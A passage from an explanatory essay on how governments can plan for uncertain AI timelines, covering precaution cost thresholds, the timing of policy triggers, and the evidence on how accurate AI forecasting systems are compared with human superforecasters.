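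In their RAND review, Sarma and colleagues advise governments to use forecasts to structure scenarios rather than build a plan around the most likely date. Defence planners already prepare for a war over Taiwan without first agreeing on its probability. Negele, Juijn and colleagues take this approach in *Europe and the Geopolitics of AGI* (2025), where they conclude that AGI could plausibly arrive between 2030 and 2040, or earlier, and that this is enough reason for Europe to prepare. Deciding that such a range is plausible still requires a judgement about probability, but a much less demanding one than choosing a year.

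Sarma and colleagues at RAND recommend matching each policy to the evidence most relevant to it. Security measures should respond to what AI can do in tests, without waiting for it to be widely used. Help for workers can respond to actual job losses. Support for research should continue regardless of the forecasts. Governments should also agree on observable triggers for reassessing their assumptions, such as AI completing software projects that take several weeks or automating more than half of AI research. Sarma and colleagues don't want these triggers to set off automatic responses, because the right response will depend on circumstances nobody can foresee.

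Danzig, a former US Navy secretary, puts less trust in foresight. He accepts that governments will keep making long-term predictions and should try to improve them, but he wants them to plan as if those predictions will probably be wrong. The Pentagon designed its armoured vehicles to fight the Soviet Union and then used them in Iraq, where roadside bombs caused 50 to 80% of American deaths between mid-2005 and early 2008. All the main types of bomb had appeared by 2005, but the Pentagon did not act on a request for better-protected vehicles until late 2007.

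Danzig proposes five remedies. Governments should make decisions faster but leave some design choices until late in a project. They should also have factories that can switch products, choose equipment adaptable to new uses, buy more equipment meant to last only a few years, and support competing designs.

Short-lived equipment can cost more per year if the forecast is right, but less if it is wrong. For example, a $10 billion system that lasts 20 years costs $500 million a year, while a $3 billion system that lasts five years costs $600 million a year. But if a change in AI makes the first system useless after eight years, it will have cost $1.25 billion a year. The $10 billion system is cheaper only if it stays useful for about 17 years or more.

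Danzig's assumption is probably too sweeping. Some long-range forecasts do well, such as population forecasts and the nuclear specialists' ten-year forecasts. Adaptable equipment also still requires prediction, because someone has to decide which changes it should adapt to. His advice is most convincing for what forecasters predict worst, such as how a rival will use a new capability.

Ord wants people to divide their effort between preparing for an early and a late arrival of transformative AI, which he defines in a sense close to Karnofsky's narrower one. When he wrote his Forethought essay, his median arrival date was 2038, and his 80% range ran from three to 100 years away. He thinks governments should prepare more for an early arrival, but that people already working on AI risk may be neglecting slower projects, such as founding a research field.

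The effect of a policy can also depend on when transformative AI arrives. Ord points out that US limits on chip exports might hold China back if transformative AI arrives soon. If it arrives in 2035, China will have had 13 years to build its own chip industry, and the limits may have helped China get ahead.

Ord estimates that a book takes about five years to have much influence, and he gave a one-in-five chance that transformative AI would arrive first. If its arrival would make the book worthless, the book keeps 80% of its expected value. If the chance is 60%, the book keeps only 40%, and a quick project worth half as much as the book might be a better choice. People who spread their effort therefore still need rough probabilities to decide how much to put into each kind of work.

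### When a precaution is worth its cost

For some decisions, planners only need to know whether a probability is above a certain level. If a precaution costs *C* and would reduce the loss by *L* if the danger occurred, it is worth taking when *p* × *L* is greater than *C*. The threshold is therefore:

*p* = *C* / *L*

A power company, for example, might consider spending $2 million on manual controls that would let engineers restart the grid by hand after an AI-assisted cyberattack. An attack in the next ten years would cost $150 million without the controls and $50 million with them. The controls would save $100 million if an attack happened, so they are worth buying if the chance of one is above 2/100, or 2%. One forecaster may put that chance at 5% and another at 40%, but both should support buying the controls. If the controls cost $30 million, the threshold would be 30%, and the company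 would need to work out which forecaster was closer.

The threshold also depends on how well the precaution works and what else it does. If the $2 million controls worked only half the time, the threshold would rise to 4%. If they always worked and also saved $1 million in ordinary storms, their net cost would fall to $1 million and the threshold to 1%.

People may still disagree about an AI precaution even if it is worth taking at any probability of disaster above 2%. In METR's pilot survey, the median expert gave each of four extreme events a probability above 18%, while the median superforecaster gave each a probability below 0.5%. They would disagree about any precaution whose threshold falls between those figures. For both to support a precaution, the loss it averts would have to be at least 200 times its cost.

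Very large losses cause the opposite problem. If a disaster would cost $10 trillion, spending $10 billion to prevent it is worthwhile at any probability above 0.1%, and people can make the same argument for many other precautions. Sarma and colleagues warn that people can use the possibility of catastrophe to justify almost any amount of spending. They add that some harms are easy to miss, such as research that never happens because of a badly designed rule. A government that can't afford every precaution still has to compare how likely the disasters are.

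### When the trigger comes too late

The main objection to waiting for a trigger is that it may leave too little time to respond. Britain needed five years to turn its first radar experiments into a working air defence. If a defence takes five years to build and the trigger comes two years before an attack, the government has to start building three years before the trigger.

RAND's example threshold of AI completing software projects that take several weeks may leave very little time. In May 2026, Claude Mythos Preview's time horizon at 50% success was about 17 hours. At the pace METR has measured since 2023, AI would reach 80 hours, or two working weeks, about nine months later. METR's tests can't reliably measure horizons that long, so AI could pass this threshold without anyone outside the companies being able to confirm it. RAND's other example, the share of AI research that AI has automated,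 is even harder for outsiders to observe.

Ord argues in his Forethought essay that waiting for certainty leaves time for only the bluntest responses. Governments can partly avoid this by starting the slow parts of a response early and leaving only the quick parts until the event they are preparing for occurs. Sarma and colleagues suggest this for unemployment support. The laws and offices can take years to set up, but once they exist, a government can increase payments soon after job losses appear.

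Danzig describes a similar approach to vaccines. A Pentagon research programme did the slow work in advance by developing a production method that could be adapted to many viruses, so it didn't have to guess which one would cause the next epidemic. The programme showed it could make a million units of vaccine against a previously unknown virus within 16 weeks.

Some preparations can't be divided this way, and others would be late even if work on them started today. Sarma and colleagues accept that many of their proposals may not be ready in time if AGI arrives as soon as some company leaders expect, so they recommend starting immediately and prioritizing measures that governments can carry out quickly.

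## Can AI systems make these forecasts?

AI systems now forecast events a few months away about as accurately as the best human forecasters, and they do it in minutes for a few dollars. Planners would gain a great deal if this skill carried over to strategic questions about AI, but nobody has yet shown that it does.

### How an AI forecaster works

Most AI forecasters combine an ordinary language model with a *scaffold*, a program that leads the model through a research process. *FutureEval Spring Results* describes some simple bots of this kind that Metaculus runs for comparison. Each bot searches the news and gives the model a prompt of about 30 lines containing the question, its resolution rules and a summary of the search results. The model must write down how much time is left, what will happen if nothing changes, and a scenario leading to each answer. It usually forecasts five times,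 and the bot submits a combination of the five answers.

The most accurate systems do more research. One, from the company Cassi AI, splits the question into smaller ones, searches for material on each, and discards anything irrelevant or outdated. Several models then make forecasts, and another model analyses their reasoning and produces the final forecast.

Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* describes a trial in which FutureSearch's AI system estimated the probability that the rate of respiratory infections in the United States would halve by 2040. Within two minutes, the system had started three sub-agents, extra copies of a model that each research part of the question. After five minutes, it gave a probability of 7%, citing 212 sources, at a cost of $8. A rival system from Preseen gave 8.8%, and a human superforecaster gave 5 to 10%.

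The agreement is reassuring, but all three could be wrong for the same reason, and nobody will know until 2040. FutureSearch's system also wrote that halving infections would be extremely hard "without transformative AI acceleration". It's unclear how much of the 7% comes from futures in which AI speeds up medicine.

Speed is the main advantage of these systems. Telling the Future (2026), a newsletter by a forecaster who works with Preseen, reports that a model can do in half an hour what would take the writer a week. For a question about an Ethiopian election, Preseen's system read results in Amharic from the electoral board's documents. The system can therefore look up base rates for almost every part of a question, where a person would often have to guess. But the writer finds that AI forecasters sometimes show overconfidence, misapply probability or miss connections that other forecasters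 would make.

Averaging several runs of a model removes less error than averaging independent forecasts would, because the runs use the same model and the same articles. If the errors of five runs were independent, averaging would cut the typical error by 55%. If the errors had a correlation of 0.8, averaging would cut it by only 8%.

### Matching the best people over a few months

The Forecasting Research Institute runs ForecastBench, which tests AI systems on questions about events that haven't happened yet, so the systems can't have learned the answers in training. Half the overall score comes from "dataset questions", which software generates from records such as share prices and conflict deaths. The other half comes from "market questions", which the institute takes from prediction markets and forecasting websites.

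In October 2025, the best model the Forecasting Research Institute had tested had a Brier score of 0.101, against 0.081 for superforecasters (lower is better). The institute's *How well can large language models predict the future?* extended the trend and projected that models would match superforecasters in late 2026. In July 2026, slightly ahead of that projection, its *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. For Cassi's system, the best of them, the one-sided p-value was 0.41, meaning that a gap at least as large in the same direction would appear 41% of the time if the system and the superforecasters were equally accurate. This doesn't prove that they are equally accurate. Cassi's system also ranked above the superforecasters on market questions, which no AI had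 done before.

In September an AI won the Metaculus Cup, a seasonal contest with hundreds of entrants, for the first time. Jeffrey Liang of Texas built the winning bot, laertes, in under 150 hours for a couple of thousand dollars, the Hindustan Times reported. Mantic, a British company's system, finished second, ahead of every human, according to CNA's *AI startup Mantic raises $25 million for superhuman forecasting* (2026). Partway through the contest, Metaculus's forecasters gave a bot a 15% chance of winning.

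Luck has a large effect on who wins, though. Only two of the top ten humans in the spring cup were also in the top ten midway through the summer cup. The world's best forecasters also don't necessarily enter.

Metaculus runs a stricter comparison in its bot tournaments. In spring 2026, ten professional forecasters answered 99 questions that the bots also answered. Metaculus picked the ten best bots using their results on other questions, so that a bot couldn't join the team by being lucky on the 99, and combined each team's forecasts. On a yes-or-no question that resolves "yes", the bots' score is:

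100 × ln(bots' probability / professionals' probability)

A score of zero means the teams did equally well, and a negative score means the professionals did better. The last column of the table shows what each average score would mean on a question where the professionals gave the actual outcome a 60% probability.

| Tournament | Bots' average score | Bots' equivalent probability |
|---|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2024 | −11.3 | 53.6% |
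| Fourth quarter of 2024 | −8.9 | 54.9% |
| First quarter of 2025 | −17.7 | 50.3% |
| Second quarter of 2025 | −20.0 | 49.1% |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | 59.3% |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | 59.8% |

The summer figures come from *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026). The professionals' lead of 0.26 points a question is far too small to distinguish from chance (two-sided p = 0.935). Four of the ten professionals still beat every bot, down from nine in the spring.

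Adding more bots to the team didn't help. A team of all 274 summer bots scored −12.08 because the weak ones made the combined forecast worse.

### Good Judgment's objections

Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' predictions, disputes the claim of parity on ForecastBench. It has a commercial interest, but the Forecasting Research Institute accepts some of its points.

The most important objection for planners is that ForecastBench has so far provided little evidence about long-range forecasts. Its questions have windows from a week to ten years, but few have resolved, and Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)* points out that most of those are short-range and dataset questions. AI has an advantage on these because it can find long records and clear base rates.

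The comparison with people is also indirect. The superforecasters answered their questions in 2024, mostly working alone and with little chance to update their forecasts. AI systems have since answered different questions, so the institute adjusts the scores for difficulty. It admits that this method becomes less reliable over time. It planned a new round with superforecasters for autumn 2026.

Some systems may also be copying market prices. When GPT-4.5 received these prices with its questions, its forecasts correlated with them at 0.994, and it gave the exact price on 26 of 122 questions. *The Copier Line*, a reanalysis of ForecastBench's market questions, found that 442 of 527 forecasters scored worse than the price they were shown, and none demonstrably beat it. An AI can therefore do well on these questions without adding any information to the market price. Copying would not help a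 planner forecast the offence–defence balance in 2034, because no market can give a reliable price for it.

Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* cites a Financial Times test on US interest-rate decisions, in which an AI system only matched the market and its explanations showed that it relied on market prices. Before the September 2025 decision, superforecasters were certain of a rate cut, while the market put the probability in the low 90s (percent). The superforecasters were right, but the market's Brier penalty would have been less than 0.01, so this example shows very little.

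Some of these objections don't apply to Metaculus's tournaments, where professionals forecast the same questions as the bots in the same season and can discuss them with one another. Good Judgment noted that the professionals had beaten the bots "by a large margin", which was true in 2025 but not in 2026. The near-tie therefore isn't just due to comparing new AI with old human forecasts. But Metaculus's questions also resolve within months.

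AI forecasters may have a more specific weakness on strategic questions. In *Evaluating Strategic Reasoning in Forecasting Agents*, expert human forecasters examined the reasoning of leading systems. They found that the main strategic failures were in assessing the incentives of political and business leaders and judging whether those leaders would do what they had announced. Forecasting who will use a new AI capability first, and against whom, depends heavily on both judgments.

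### Conditional and causal questions

Planners often want to know what will happen *if* something else does. Astral Codex Ten reports that in about 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute found that AI systems did significantly worse on such conditional questions than on ordinary ones. Researchers at the institute think AI systems are still worse at this than top superforecasters, but expect them to improve gradually. *Reasoning Under Uncertainty* (2025) found a similar weakness in much simpler problems, where language models did consistently worse with conditional probabilities than with joint ones (the chance that two things both happen). Companies already sell conditional forecasts, but that doesn't show the forecasts are accurate.

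A planner can at least check whether a system's answers are consistent. Suppose the system gives a 60% chance that attackers will have the advantage in 2034 if anyone can download the best models, and 20% if not. It also gives a 50% chance that the models will be downloadable. The overall chance should be 40%. If the system gives 30% when asked directly, at least one of its answers is wrong. The planner can run this check without waiting until 2034, though passing it doesn't make the forecasts accurate.

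Causal questions are harder, because a policy and a bad outcome may have the same cause. One remedy is to forecast outcomes separately for each set of background conditions. In the earlier example of strict rules on AI, a system would forecast the risk of catastrophe separately for dangerous and mild AI. Averaging the two cases gives a risk of 11% without the rules and 5.5% with them. This correctly shows that the rules halve the risk, even if governments mostly pass them when AI is dangerous.

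People can't make a separate forecast for every combination of many conditions. Ten yes-or-no conditions produce 1,024 combinations. At $8 each, AI forecasts for all of them would cost about $8,200, while a single forecast from human superforecasters can cost over $10,000. But leaving out an important condition, such as how dangerous the AI is, could still make rules for AI developers look harmful. Including the wrong condition could also distort the forecasts. If the rules work by making developers spend more on safety, holding that spending fixed would hide the benefit.

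*ForecastBench-Sim* (Lee, Merrill and Karger, 2026) tests forecasters on Freeciv, a strategy game in which players build rival civilisations. A forecaster receives a report on the state of the game and predicts what will happen, and then the game continues. Unlike history, the game can be rerun, so researchers can check the effect of a change directly by going back to the same point, changing one thing and playing on. They can also ask about any time horizon and produce as many rare disasters as they need.

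Chance still affects each game, so the researchers have to replay the game many times. To have an 80% chance of detecting that a change raises the probability of war from 50% to 60%, they would need about 390 games with the change and 390 without it. Running that many games is practical in Freeciv, but researchers can't replay world politics.

The game could show how much worse AI systems are at causal questions than at ordinary ones, if they are worse at all. It can't show how accurate they would be about the real world, because Freeciv's rules list every technology that can ever exist and its rulers don't change their plans in response to forecasts. The gap between question types might be similar in the real world even if the accuracy isn't, but that is still an assumption.

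### Questions about AI itself

AI systems that make forecasts have underestimated AI progress, as have human forecasters. In the summer of 2026, top forecasters of both kinds gave only a 5% chance that AI would solve a Millennium Prize problem that year. In September, OpenAI published its solution to one of them, the Navier–Stokes problem. Events given a 5% chance should happen about one time in 20, so this miss alone proves little, but Astral Codex Ten reports that both groups have underestimated AI every year.

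Their methods may contribute to this. In the prompt for its own bots, Metaculus writes that good forecasters give extra weight to the status quo, because the world usually changes slowly. That is sensible advice for most questions, and 67% of the yes-or-no questions in the spring tournament resolved "no". But starting from past base rates has worked badly for questions about AI, and adding more bots with the same habit would not correct the mistake.

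Researchers at the Forecasting Research Institute say that asking a model to assume fast progress, for example by adopting the views of the AI Futures Project, doesn't fix the problem. The model gives higher estimates on every question about AI without really working out what fast progress would imply.

This makes the answers particularly misleading on strategic questions, where faster progress should raise some probabilities and lower others. If AI improves very quickly, it is more likely to find most of the flaws in hospital software by 2030, but hospitals may be less likely to fix them before criminals attack. A model that raises both estimates would predict that hospitals will be better defended, when faster progress might leave them more exposed.

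Planners could instead ask AI systems a conditional question, such as whether export controls would help if superintelligence arrived by 2030. But it is doubtful that the systems answer such questions well. Whatever causes them to underestimate progress might also distort their reasoning about its effects.

### Long windows and models from the past

Good AI forecasters are too new for anyone to have scored their forecasts over five or ten years. Yann Riviere, a forecaster at Mantic, thinks people still have an advantage over periods of years, according to the Hindustan Times, but no one has tested this rigorously.

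Companies already test their systems on questions whose answers are known. Epoch AI's *BTF-3* describes a test by FutureSearch in which AI agents forecast 1,907 resolved questions using a frozen copy of the internet, so they can't look up the answers. Using resolved questions gives results immediately, but the model must not have learned the answers in training, which limits the test to fairly recent events.

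A longer test needs a model trained only on text from before a past date. Researchers could then ask it about the following decade and score its answers immediately. *Instruction Tuning Chronologically Consistent Language Models* (He, Lv and colleagues, 2025) describes a family of chat models built this way. *A Language Model from 1913* (2026) reports that other teams have trained models with yearly cutoffs between 2000 and 2024. A model with a 2014 cutoff, for example, could make five- and ten-year forecasts about 2019 and 2024.

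The best-known model of this kind is talkie, which Nick Levine, David Duvenaud and Alec Radford trained on text from before 1931. *Introducing talkie* measures how much probability the model gives to the wording of short descriptions of later events. This probability falls for events after 1930, especially those in the 1950s and 1960s, and then levels off. It is only a rough measure of foresight, since a sentence can be improbable because of an unfamiliar word rather than an unexpected event. Some of talkie's explicit predictions are badly wrong. The Decoder's *Here is what an LLM that knows nothing after 1930 thinks* reports that its answers describe a second world war as unlikely and 2026 as a world of steamships and railways.

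Those failures don't show that today's best systems would do badly over long periods. Talkie is small by current standards and was trained on far less text. He and colleagues treat their models' results as a conservative lower bound on forecasting accuracy. If a weak model makes good ten-year forecasts, a stronger one probably can too. But bad forecasts from a weak model could mean either that the model was too weak or that the events were unpredictable.

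Later knowledge can also get into the training text. One model trained on London texts from 1800 to 1875 produces the phrase "Digitized by Google". That slip is easy to spot, but a modern editor's footnote about how a war ended could improve the model's score without anyone noticing. Question writers also know what happened, and may ask about computers because computers turned out to matter.

The number of separate tests is also small, because the years from 1914 to 2023 contain only 11 non-overlapping decades, however many questions researchers ask about each. Models with recent cutoffs are the most useful for testing forecasts of AI, because researchers could ask a model with a 2014 cutoff about the AI of 2024. But these questions would all cover the same period of unusually fast progress, and a model could do well on all of them by making one correct assumption about computing power.
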